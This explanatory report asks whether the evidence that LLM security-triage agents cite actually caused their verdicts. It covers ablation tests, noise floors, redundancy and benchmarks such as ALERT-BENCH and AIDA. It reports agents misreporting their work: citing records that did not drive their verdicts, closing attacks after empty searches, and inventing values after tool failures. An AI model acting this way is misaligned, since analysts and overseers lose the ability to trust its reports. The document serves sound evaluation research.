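# Whether the evidence an investigating AI agent reports caused its verdict

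## What an investigating agent reports, and what it means for evidence to cause a verdict

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of attack. Detection software sends the team an alert, a short notice, when recorded activity matches a rule, such as a login from an unfamiliar country or a program running a scrambled command. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. Many of the others are "benign triggers", where the rule has matched correctly and the activity looks suspicious but is legitimate in that organisation. Somebody has to check the local circumstances before dismissing these alerts.

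That checking is called tier-1 triage. An analyst opens the alert, searches the logs around it, and either closes it or escalates it to more senior colleagues. The searches usually run on a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many machines in one place. Wrongly closing an alert is worse than needlessly escalating one, which only wastes an analyst's time, because a closed alert may never be reviewed again and the attack can continue.

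An investigating agent takes over this work. It is a large language model that queries data sources through tools and then returns a verdict, its final classification of the case as benign, malicious or something similar. The surrounding software gives the model the text of the alert. The model writes a query, a tool runs it, and the records go back to the model as more text. The model then writes another query, or stops and writes its report. The queries, the returned records and the findings that the agent cites make up its evidence trail. Companies also use agents of this kind to investigate suspected fraud and database faults.

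The trail in such a report may be the reason for the verdict, or the model might have returned the same verdict without any of the records and fetched them because its instructions called for an investigation. Readers will naturally take the trail as the reason, but the two cases can look identical on the analyst's screen.

### What three agents hand to the analyst

Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* documents the agent built into the company's security platform. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The agent runs and refines log searches, looks up addresses and file fingerprints in a threat database, explains command lines in plain language, and reconstructs which program started which. Its report opens with a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level and a summary of how the agent reached its conclusion. A timeline of the steps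 and suggestions for further work follow. The first step in the timeline is a quick assessment of the alert's own details and metadata, and the investigation ends there if the agent classes the alert as low risk. Some "false positive" verdicts therefore come before most of the documented evidence-gathering.

The triage agent in Microsoft Defender handles emails that users report as phishing and, in preview, a growing list of cloud and identity alerts. It classifies each as a true or false positive, resolves the false positives itself, and leaves the true positives open for an analyst. The analyst sees a card with the verdict and the "incriminating evidence that informed the decision", a diagram of the agent's workflow, and a button for viewing the steps it took.

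Anthropic (2026) built CLUE ("Claude Looks Up Evidence") for its own security team. CLUE marks each alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score so that analysts know where to look first. It can read Slack messages, internal documents and code as well as logs, and averages 25 tool calls and nearly 11 queries per session. The company stores every transcript. It reports that the share of false positives among alerts fell from about one in three to 7%, but says accuracy is harder to quantify than speed. The team is still working out how often Claude catches what analysts would have missed, and the reverse.

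Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends that other companies use a similar design. A company should give a model read-only access to the logs and a minimal set of tools (query, think, report), and have it produce a structured disposition that a person can accept, reject or escalate. The paper suggests starting with one rule that has a high false-positive rate and measuring the model's agreement with a human reviewer for two weeks. This is a sensible check on verdicts, but when nearly all of a rule's alerts are false alarms, an agent could ignore every record it fetched, dismiss every alert, and still agree with the reviewer nearly all the time.

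Microsoft and Anthropic both claim to provide more than a list of what the agent did. Microsoft's phrase "informed the decision" implies that the evidence affected the decision, and Anthropic writes that the transcripts let anyone audit exactly what Claude examined "and how it reached its conclusions". A transcript can establish what Claude examined, but a claim about how it reached its conclusions is causal, and a list of steps cannot establish that, even if the steps are in the right order.

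### Four questions that come apart

A reader of such a report might want to know whether the verdict is correct, whether the queries really ran, whether the records support the verdict, and whether the verdict depends on those records.

Checking correctness requires some outside knowledge of what happened. Whether the queries ran is the easiest to check, because anyone can compare the report with the tools' own logs. The cited records support the verdict if they justify it, whether or not the agent used them, so a careful reader can judge support from the records alone. The verdict depends on the evidence if changing the evidence would change the verdict or its probability. Dependence is a fact about the agent, so testing it requires changing the evidence and running the agent again.

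*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard for when an agent's action, such as issuing a refund, is supported. It lists the requirements for each action and counts the action as supported only if the agent has already established every one of them for the right item. An agent that reads an amount of $49.99 from one charge has established nothing about a second charge, even if the amounts are the same. The equivalent mistake in a security investigation would be clearing one user because another user's login history is clean. The paper also states the limit of this kind of check. It says that the available context and the record of what the agent did are both insufficient, since "neither establishes what the model internally relied on".

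People often run the middle two questions together. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which deals with automated checking of agents' work, keeps them apart by having separate components for them. With the component that judges support switched off, the checker still confirms some claims mechanically, but it accepts the others as soon as it sees that the cited source was among those retrieved. That is a much weaker test than it sounds. In one case from *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that puts misleading material in front of research agents, the task called for a battery that was online in June. The agent's search returned a registry record listing the battery at one site, Brookmere, as under maintenance that month. The agent answered "Brookmere" anyway. The query had run, the record was real, and it refuted the answer. (The benchmark's builders picked this case by hand, so it says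 nothing about how common such failures are.)

A second model can catch some of this. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes "expert" agents that search the data and a "critic" agent that reviews their claims against the tool calls and results behind them. In the example Slack published, an expert had rated the handling of a credential as secure. The critic found that the credential was exposed in a command line, and the final report recommended escalation. Slack introduced this structure after an early prototype, little more than a 300-word prompt, sometimes jumped to "a convenient or spurious conclusion". The critic checks whether the evidence supports a claim, and it did this well here, but it would still pass a true claim that played no part in the verdict.

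*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers questions using passages fetched for it. A citation is correct if the passage supports the sentence citing it, and faithful only if the answer causally depends on the passage. If a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a passage that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

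Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* that a model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. Their model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited the summary instead. This happened to between 9 and 15% of cited sentences across three Wikipedia-based question sets. The experiment shows that the citation followed matching words, but not whether the original answer came from the Ledger article or from the model's training, because they never removed the article.

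Four invented alerts are enough to show that any of the questions can get a "yes" while any other gets a "no".

| Invented case | Verdict correct? | Queries ran? | Records support it? | Verdict depends on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes every alert from a noisy rule. The records it fetches do show routine maintenance. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logs show an administrator running an attack tool, and the agent returns "malicious". It was an authorised test that no log mentions. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
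| The agent closes an alert because the machine's name contains "test". The activity was in fact harmless. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent writes that a file matched known malware without having looked it up, and returns "malicious". The file was malware. | Yes | No | As written, yes | Yes |

Dependence is not good in itself, because a verdict can depend on a record that should not have affected it, as in the third row.

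### Dependence as a difference between two probabilities

Let E be all the evidence in front of the agent and e one piece of it. For a verdict of "malicious", the dependence on e is

P(malicious given E) − P(malicious given E without e).

These probabilities are over repeated runs of the agent, and are not the agent's stated confidence or the chance that the alert is a real attack. If the agent returns "malicious" in 90% of runs with the record and 40% without it, the dependence is 0.50. A negative dependence means that the record moved the agent towards "benign". Evidence ablation means removing or masking a piece of evidence and running the agent again to see whether the verdict changes.

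Both terms need repeated runs, including the one where nothing changes. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same alert can produce different queries and, occasionally, a different verdict. The noise floor is how often the verdict changes between runs when nothing has been altered. Without knowing it, a tester who deletes a record and sees the verdict flip can't tell whether the deletion caused the change.

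An agent's answer can change often even when it is rerun on the same evidence. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about long videos by retrieving frames from them. One condition scrambled the retrieved frames, keeping their layout but destroying the picture. The other sent the intact frames through the same pipeline again. Scrambling changed the answer in 63.9% of replays, but the answer also changed in 34.6% of replays with intact frames. The effect of the evidence is the difference, 29.3 percentage points, which is less than half of the 63.9%. Rerunning only the last step, with the written descriptions of the frames held fixed, still changed 17.7% of answers, so a good part of the noise comes in earlier, when the model describes the frames again.

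Khan and Bhuyan use the same subtraction, and add that the unaltered rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. In their main experiment it was zero by construction, because the model always chose its most probable next word and removing the planted text restored the original input exactly. In another variant, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted how often the answer cited that passage anywhere. The raw rate was 79 to 90%, but the rate with nothing planted was 100%, so the planting had made citations of that passage less frequent.

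Investigating agents in real use will rarely have a noise floor of zero. Anthropic writes that CLUE may investigate the same alert differently on different days, and considers this a feature because the second path sometimes finds what the first missed. This variation can help catch attacks, but it also means that every test of whether a verdict depends on the evidence needs more runs. Google's interface has a button for rerunning an investigation and lists each run separately, so a customer could estimate the noise floor by hand by rerunning the same investigation many times.

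### A worked example, and what redundancy does to it

The following numbers are invented. An agent investigates a suspicious login, returns the verdict "malicious" and cites one record, an entry in the identity system's log. A second log, from the laptop, shows the same login. A tester runs the agent 20 times in each of three conditions.

| Condition (invented) | "Malicious" verdicts | Share | Drop from all evidence | Standard error |
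|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence | 18 of 20 | 0.90 | | |
| Without the cited record | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Without the cited record and the second log | 6 of 20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The standard error measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance if the tester repeated the whole test. For two shares p and q from n runs each, it is the square root of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / n, the same formula AlHamidi and colleagues derive for their score. This gives √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 20] = √0.0109, or about 0.10, for the first comparison and √[(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 20] = √0.015, or about 0.12, for the second.

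A drop of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.10 is indistinguishable from zero. The drop of 0.60 is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Based on the first row, two unaltered runs picked at random would disagree about 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 18% of the time, which is the noise floor.

The third condition shows that the verdict depended heavily on the fact of the login, which the agent could read in either of two records. Records are redundant evidence when each is enough for the verdict, so that removing only one doesn't change it. Someone who had stopped after the second condition would therefore have wrongly concluded that the cited record played no part in the verdict.

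The third condition can also mislead, because the verdict may have depended on the second log alone. To check this, the tester adds a fourth condition that removes the second log and leaves the cited record. If the agent still answers "malicious" in about 17 or 18 runs of 20, either record is enough to produce the verdict. If it does so in 6, the verdict depended on the second log, even though the agent cited the other record.

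Philosophers have long known this problem. The simplest test of a cause is whether the effect would have failed to happen without it. By that test, as Chockler and Halpern note in *Responsibility and Blame*, no single vote causes the result of an election won 11 to 0. They instead count how many other things would have to change before a given factor became decisive. If that number is N, the factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). In the election, five voters would have to switch before a sixth could tip the result, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. If either login record is enough for the verdict, and we treat the verdict as all or nothing, removing the other record makes the cited one decisive, so its degree is 1/2.

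In their harder example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, which requires a model that includes whose rock hit the bottle, not just who threw. Deleting records from an agent's input gives only the equivalent of a list of who threw.

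Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how much redundancy matters in long documents full of charts and tables. About one in five of their test questions from one standard benchmark turned on a fact that also appeared somewhere outside the location the benchmark's annotators had marked. In financial reports it was about half. They then took questions that a model had answered correctly and that had such a copy, and masked first the marked location and then every known copy. Across four models, between 41 and 56% of the correct answers survived the first masking and failed after the second. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 94% of answers survived the first and 53% survived even the second, which means either that the model had some other route to the answer or that a copy had escaped the annotators. (These are small groups, of 25 to 32 questions per model.)

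Yuan and colleagues draw a three-way distinction that applies directly to security logs. Masking one location tests whether that location is necessary, masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depends on the fact, and neither test shows which copy the model read. One login can leave traces in the identity system, the network gateway and the machine itself, so redundancy is probably normal in a SOC, and a tester should remove a fact everywhere it appears. An automatic search for the copies closed 78% of the gap between masking one location and masking them all.

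Establishing that an agent generally depends on its evidence is far easier than establishing that it did so on a particular alert. In the invented example, measuring a difference as small as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025 would take about 350 runs in each condition, which is far too many for a single alert. AlHamidi and colleagues found that the average effect over 1,258 questions was very stable from one set of replays to the next, but scores for single questions were not. With three replays per condition, a score can take only seven values, and 372 questions scored exactly zero. With ten replays, 180 of those questions had positive scores, 70 had negative scores, and 122 stayed at zero.

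### Deleting, contradicting and replacing

A piece of evidence can be changed in three ways, which test different things. Deletion removes the record. Contradiction keeps the record but changes its content to support the opposite verdict, for example by making the login come from the employee's usual laptop. Substitution replaces the record with something else, such as a record from an unrelated case or somebody's assurance that they have already checked. Lin and colleagues use deletion and contradiction, making a decisive record unavailable in one version of a task and altering a field in another.

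Deleting evidence could change an agent's verdict even if the agent ignores the content of that evidence. For example, an agent might return "malicious" whenever it has three log entries to cite and "inconclusive" whenever it has two. Deleting one of the three entries would always change its verdict, although contradicting one never would. Contradiction is therefore the better test of whether the agent uses a record's content. However, an altered record may conflict with others that the tester forgot to alter, and the agent may then be reacting to the conflict. Substitution both removes the old record and adds a new one, so it needs its own control. Khan and Bhuyan ran one when they swapped in passages from unrelated questions before planting words in them. With nothing planted, their models cited the swapped-in passage in 17 of 7,625 records, so the swap alone had little effect in that setting,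 though they could not have known this in advance.

Deleting a record can also leave a visible gap, which is itself information. If a query returns "record unavailable", the agent may have reason for suspicion, since attackers do wipe logs. An agent can also take an empty result as a sign that all is well, a habit that Tsegai and colleagues found in alert triage. In either case the tester measures the effect of losing the record combined with the agent's reaction to the gap. A cleaner way is to return the remaining records with no trace of the missing one. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents, does roughly this by deleting one document from a ranked list of ten and giving the agent the other nine. Scrambling a record's content while keeping its form, as AlHamidi and colleagues did with video frames, avoids the gap but leaves evidence that is obviously damaged.

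### Freezing the investigation or letting it continue

The tester also has to choose what happens after the change. One option is to remove one record from the finished transcript, leave everything else fixed, and have the model write only the final verdict again. This isolates the last step. But agents make notes as they go, so the transcript may still contain a redundant copy of the removed evidence, such as the agent's own sentence "the login came from an unknown device."

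The alternative is replay, which means keeping the logged steps up to a chosen point, changing one thing there and letting the agent continue. *Bridge Evidence* does this by deleting a document, and claims that whatever the agent then does differently is attributable to that document "and to nothing else". This holds only if the agent would have repeated itself exactly had nothing been changed. If not, unaltered replays from the same point are needed to measure how much its behavior varies without the deletion.

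Runs can diverge quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its options at the first step and ran it again. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical vocabulary. By then the agent is seeing different evidence in each run, so comparing the verdicts means comparing two different investigations.

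Freezing avoids that problem but assumes that later actions and observations would have stayed the same. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026), which estimates the value of an agent's components by rescoring recorded runs, states that it relies on this assumption. Its estimates are optimistic, because in reality one error would have led to others. With evidence, freezing can also err in the opposite direction and make a record look more important than it was to the investigation as a whole. An agent that loses the record may search again, find the same fact in another log and return the same verdict. The right method therefore depends on the claim being tested. Freezing suits the claim that the agent used a record when it wrote the verdict, while replay suits the claim that it would have closed the alert without that record.

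### Stated confidence

Google's agent and CLUE both attach a confidence to their verdicts, but that number shouldn't stand in for everything described above. The usual standard for such numbers is calibration, which is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of verdicts at that confidence that are right. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 verdicts it gives at 0.9 should be correct.

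Two common scores compare stated confidence with outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. If an agent gives ten verdicts at 0.9 and eight are right, its score is (8 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.17. Expected calibration error groups the verdicts by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 60 verdicts at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and 40 verdicts at 0.6 are right 65% of the time, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

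Neither calculation uses the evidence trail. Shuffling the cited records among the alerts, so that every verdict came with evidence from another case, would not change either score.

An agent can also do well on these measures without reading any evidence. Suppose that 95% of the alerts from some rule are harmless, and the agent answers "benign, 0.95" to every one, each time attaching a few log entries as its reasons. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, which looks excellent. Yet its account of its reasons is false every time, and out of each hundred alerts it closes five real attacks with the same confidence and the same kind of log entries as the rest. An agent that scored lower than 0.0475 on the same alerts would have to be getting information about individual cases from somewhere, but the score could not show whether that information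 came from the cited records or from the wording of the alert.

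## Security alerts: verdicts of "benign" after searches that found nothing

In October 2026 Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test in which agents investigate security alerts by searching logs. It records every search and its result, so anyone can compare what an agent found with what it decided. The alerts come from a recorded simulation of a small company's network. Over four days, an attacker probed the company's web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in the website software WordPress. The researchers replayed the recording through Wazuh, an open-source security monitoring system (SIEM), and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity.

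The agent starts with a single alert and has to dismiss or escalate it. It can search for other alerts by rule, host and time, look up an address or user name, count alerts, and ask for unusual patterns. It never sees the correct answer. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Design | How it investigates | Tool calls allowed | Attacks missed | False-negative rate |
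|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Reads the alert, makes a few searches and answers | 3 | 91 | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 5 | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 5 per run | 122 | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | 115 | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 10 | 158 | 70.2% |

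(The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other scores in the paper.) Each design investigated each alert once, for a total of 6,235 investigations. Without repeat runs, there is no measure of how much verdicts vary between identical runs, so the study can show patterns across many alerts but not whether a particular verdict would change on a rerun.

Even the best design missed two in five attacks. More computation didn't help. CoVe used over six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most attacks of any design. The agents rarely mistook benign alerts for attacks, and Direct-Prompt's scores imply one false alarm among the 1,022 benign alerts.

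### What an empty search is worth

The ReAct design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The corresponding figures were 96.2% and 37.6% for Self-Refine, and 80.0% and 27.6% for Direct-Prompt. ReAct also escalated fewer attacks as empty results accumulated during an investigation, from 86.5% when no search came back empty to 11.9% after two empty results.

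An empty result can be perfectly good evidence. If an alert reports a suspicious login, and a well-aimed search shows that the account did nothing afterwards, the login is more likely to be harmless. How much more likely depends on how often the same search would come back empty during a real attack. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the alert is benign should be multiplied by

P(no records given benign) / P(no records given attack).

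If this ratio is 1, finding nothing carries no information. The published counts allow a rough estimate, which leaves out the few investigations that found no records but escalated the alert anyway. The sample contains 1,022 benign alerts and 225 attacks, or odds of 4.54 to 1. Among the investigations that found no records and ended in dismissal, 937 concerned benign alerts and 211 concerned attacks, or odds of 4.44 to 1. The ratio is therefore about 0.98, so the agents would have been right about as often if they had closed the same number of alerts at random.

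An empty result can be worthless if the search tool could not interpret the query. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that return the same successful, empty response whether nothing matched or the query was not recognized. On one service that searches for people by job, the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while "vice_president" returned none and no error message. The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary tasks on services with partly undocumented vocabularies. In 94 runs, the last search came back empty. The models had tried a different value in only 11 of these runs and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94, they told the user that no such records existed, though most answers contained some hedging. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used, and they did not test security logs, but a search for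 a host name or a file path can fail in the same way.

Tsegai and colleagues use the benign alerts as a control. The share of these alerts that the agents dismissed changed by at most 2.8 percentage points depending on whether the searches found anything. They take this to mean that empty searches matter mainly when the alert is an attack. The control is weaker than it looks because the agents dismissed about 97% of benign alerts overall, leaving the share almost no room to rise.

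Empty searches also explain only part of the failure. At least one search returned a record in 391 of the 602 attacks missed across the five designs.

### Whether finding nothing caused the dismissal

These findings are correlational, because nobody experimentally removed or restored an agent's records. Some attack alerts may be harder to recognise than others. For example, a request for an ordinary-looking web page gives an agent little to search for and little reason for suspicion, so it could lead to both an empty search and a verdict of "benign" even if the empty search didn't cause the verdict.

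The paper's figures allow a partial test of this, because often only one of two designs found records for the same alert. The percentages imply that Direct-Prompt found records for 170 of the attack alerts and ReAct for 155. The paper reports 120 alerts for which both found records, so only Direct-Prompt found them for 50 alerts and only ReAct for 35.

| Attack alerts for which | Number | Direct-Prompt escalated | ReAct escalated |
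|---|---|---|---|
| Both designs found records | 120 | 85 | 79 |
| Only Direct-Prompt found records | 50 | 38 | 0 or 1 |
| Only ReAct found records | 35 | at most 11 | 29 |
| Neither found records | 20 | at most 11 | 0 or 1 |

The two middle rows compare the two designs on the same alerts, using the same model. On those 85 alerts, whichever design found records escalated 67, and the one that found none escalated at most 12. The difficulty of the alerts can't explain a gap that large. Neither can a general difference between the designs, because they did about equally well when both found records.

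The agent's first reading of an alert could still explain both the empty search and the benign verdict. If the agent happens to read the alert as a routine error, it may search for the wrong thing, find nothing and dismiss the alert. Ruling this out requires a test that withholds records in a controlled way, so that the tester rather than the agent determines what a search returns.

The missing records seem to have existed, so it looks as if the agents found nothing because of how they searched. AIDA, a more elaborate agent that Tsegai and colleagues built after this study, used the same search tools and retrieved at least one record in each of the 225 attack investigations. (This is weak evidence, because the only record a search returns may be the original alert.) Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, analysed alerts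 from the same recording and found that the attack's web-server errors, which made up almost a third of its Wazuh alerts, came in two short bursts within two minutes. A search of the right machine at the right minute should have returned many of them.

Tsegai and colleagues also report that four of the five designs retrieved less before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. More retrieval before dismissals would be preferable, but the gap may only reflect the kinds of alert involved. Most dismissals concerned harmless events such as successful mail logins, while most escalations concerned web-server errors, which came in bursts and so had more related records to find.

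### Reversals without new records

Self-Refine and CoVe both reach a verdict and then review it, so their transcripts show what the review changed. Self-Refine reversed 95 verdicts, of which 79 had been correct and 16 had been wrong. CoVe reversed 157, of which 132 had been correct and 25 had been wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe withdrew 79 escalations and made 78 new ones, so it escalated about as many alerts as before, but the number of attacks among them fell from 121 to 67.

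In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the review retrieved no new records, so the agent reached the opposite verdict from the same evidence. In those cases, the records alone did not determine the verdict.

Self-review can help. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed their own answers without outside help, and on average the answers improved on every benchmark. On logic puzzles, where a model can check its solution against the stated conditions, the review turned a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, it did so in up to 13.25%. The two triage designs turned 6.3% and 10.6% of all their verdicts from right to wrong, which is within that range, but they corrected only 1.3% and 2.0%. This may be because a triage verdict has no stated conditions to check it against.

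### Two rule numbers that give the answer away

The rule number alone identifies 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, a weakness that matters for any claim about evidence. Wazuh attaches a rule number to every alert, and Tsegai and colleagues list how many sampled alerts came from each rule. Rule 31101, for a web request that ended in an error, produced 187 attack alerts and no benign ones. Rule 31151, for repeated errors of this kind from one source, produced another 33 attack alerts and no benign ones.

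A program could therefore escalate every alert from these two rules, dismiss the rest and never search a log. It would catch 220 attacks, miss 5 and raise no false alarms. The paper's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of escalated alerts that are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the agent escalates). With TP for attacks caught, FP for false alarms and FN for attacks missed,

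F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 440 / 445 = 0.989.

The five designs scored between 0.371 and 0.744.

Choosing those two rules requires knowing the answers, so this program is no use in a real SOC. But Uetz and colleagues did nearly as well without the answers, ranking the scenario's Wazuh alerts by the severity level that comes with each rule. They scored 0.99 on a measure where 1 means that every attack alert ranks above every benign one and 0.5 is chance. The same method averaged only 0.72 across their eight sets of alerts, so this scenario is unusually easy. They argue that anyone proposing a language model for triage should compare it with ranking methods that take little compute, which seems right.

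An agent could therefore score very well on ALERT-BENCH by reading only the alert, so high accuracy on this test cannot show that the agent used the evidence it reported.

### AIDA: a committed verdict, a challenger and a judge

As a remedy, Tsegai and colleagues propose AIDA, which divides the investigation among four components. The components share a ledger, a record where they can add entries but can't change or delete them.

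1. The Strategist, a language model, decides what to look for and requests up to five searches per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and enters the outcome in the ledger as records found, nothing found or search failed.
3. The Strategist commits to a thesis, which is a proposed verdict with a confidence and the ledger entries that support it.
4. The Adversary, a separate call to the model, receives the thesis and the evidence without the Strategist's reasoning. It checks whether the facts in the thesis appear in the ledger, and then points to entries that contradict the verdict or names evidence that is missing.
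5. The Judge, another separate call, gives the final verdict or orders a new round to fetch specific evidence. There can be up to three rounds.

The Judge applies a stricter standard to dismissals than to escalations. Escalating requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while dismissing requires either evidence that explains the activity as benign or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case, and an empty search is not enough by itself.

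In the paper's example, the alert is for a successful mail login by the user rebecca.blake. The Strategist finds seven logins in three minutes from one address, infers that a script made them, and proposes "true positive" with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objects that the ledger contains no failed logins and no logins from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge agrees and correctly dismisses the alert.

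Separating failed searches from empty ones is a sensible precaution. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to use tools that never returned a usable value. Under a typical deployment prompt, the model always admitted this when the tool reported an error, but when the tool reported success and returned an empty result, 8.1% of answers contained a made-up value or a false excuse. The precaution doesn't catch badly aimed searches, because they run without error and the Executor will file them under "nothing found" along with the well-aimed ones.

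On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 of 0.958. It missed 7 of the 225 attacks, a false-negative rate of 3.1%, and escalated 18.4% of alerts. The other designs escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%, but attacks make up 18.0% of the sample, so an agent must escalate at least that share to catch them all. AIDA made about twice as many tool calls before dismissing an alert (4.79) as before escalating one (2.27).

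To find out which parts were responsible, Tsegai and colleagues removed them in turn and reran the agent on 300 of the alerts, including 54 attacks.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Without the Judge | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Without the Adversary | 0.929 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
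| Full AIDA | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models process. Only removing the Judge made a statistically detectable difference to F1. Adding the Adversary more than doubled the cost and raised F1 by 0.006, which could easily be chance. The case for a reviewer with a fresh context is also unsettled outside security. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts, and found that a review in a new session beat a second review in the original session but did not clearly beat a single review there.

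In the first row of the table, the Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system, so the improvement in missed attacks was present before any thesis was challenged. The full run on 1,247 alerts is consistent with this. The Judge overturned 31 theses, all of them proposals to escalate a benign alert, so the Adversary and the Judge reduced false alarms but did not catch any additional attacks. Every investigation ended in its first round, so the Judge never used its power to request more evidence.

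The Strategist's instructions may explain why it did so much better than ReAct with the same model and search tools. They say that a missed attack is far worse than a needless escalation, and that the model should try other searches when one finds little. They also say that the alert's own content is often the only signal, that finding nothing else doesn't make an alert benign, and that signs of an attacker's tools in the alert are enough to escalate it. None of the ablations separates the effect of this wording from that of the division into roles.

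These instructions could have helped by making the model search better or by making it escalate based on the text of the alert alone. In the second case, AIDA's verdicts would depend less on the retrieved records than ReAct's did, but its ledger would still list those records as support. The published results fit either explanation. Rerunning AIDA with the search results removed would distinguish them.

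The researchers also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. On a second scenario, with 337 alerts of which about 20 were attacks, AIDA scored 0.927 without further changes, so the gains are not limited to the first scenario. It missed one attack there. The Strategist searched for a web path that occurred only once, got back only the original alert, and proposed to dismiss it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed.

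### What access to the logs changed in Oslo

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, April 2026) comes closer to an experiment on evidence. The researchers took two half-hour stretches of logs from one web server, one during an attack and one from a quiet period. They gave four small models an invented alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour".

In the baseline condition, the model received the alert and a statistical summary of the network logs, including totals and the most frequent warnings and addresses. In the other condition, the model also used a first call to choose from prepared queries, optionally write one of its own, and search the text logs for keywords. It summarised the results in a second call, and in a third it gave the verdict or asked for one more round. Each figure below is the share of 100 runs that ended in "malicious".

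| Model | Attack logs, summary only | Attack logs, with queries | Quiet logs, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 1% |

With only the summary, no model ever flagged the attack. Of those 400 runs, 264 ended in "uncertain" and 136 in "benign". The last column matters as much as the jump between the first two, because it rules out the possibility that the longer procedure simply makes models say "malicious" more often. With the procedure fixed, exchanging one set of logs for the other changed the probability of that verdict by between 0.81 and 1.00. This is dependence on the logs as a whole. (The quiet period was harder to close. GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" in all 100 runs.)

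The comparison can't show which evidence was responsible. One published verdict cites 286 failed logins for a user called daryl and a large number of malformed web requests. Either might have been enough, or the model might have needed both, and Eilertsen and colleagues did not remove one and keep the other. Their procedure also added the queries, the keyword search, the summary and the possible second round all at once. The instructions for the first call listed repeated login failures and scanning among the things to look for, and this attack involved both. The test used only one attack, so the 100 runs measure how stable the verdict is on that case and provide little evidence about others.

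Testing the failed logins separately would require deleting them from the logs before the first query, because the call that gives the verdict receives only a summary. That summary, produced by an earlier call, mentions only selected records and already suggests what they mean.

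## Business tasks: withholding or contradicting a decisive record

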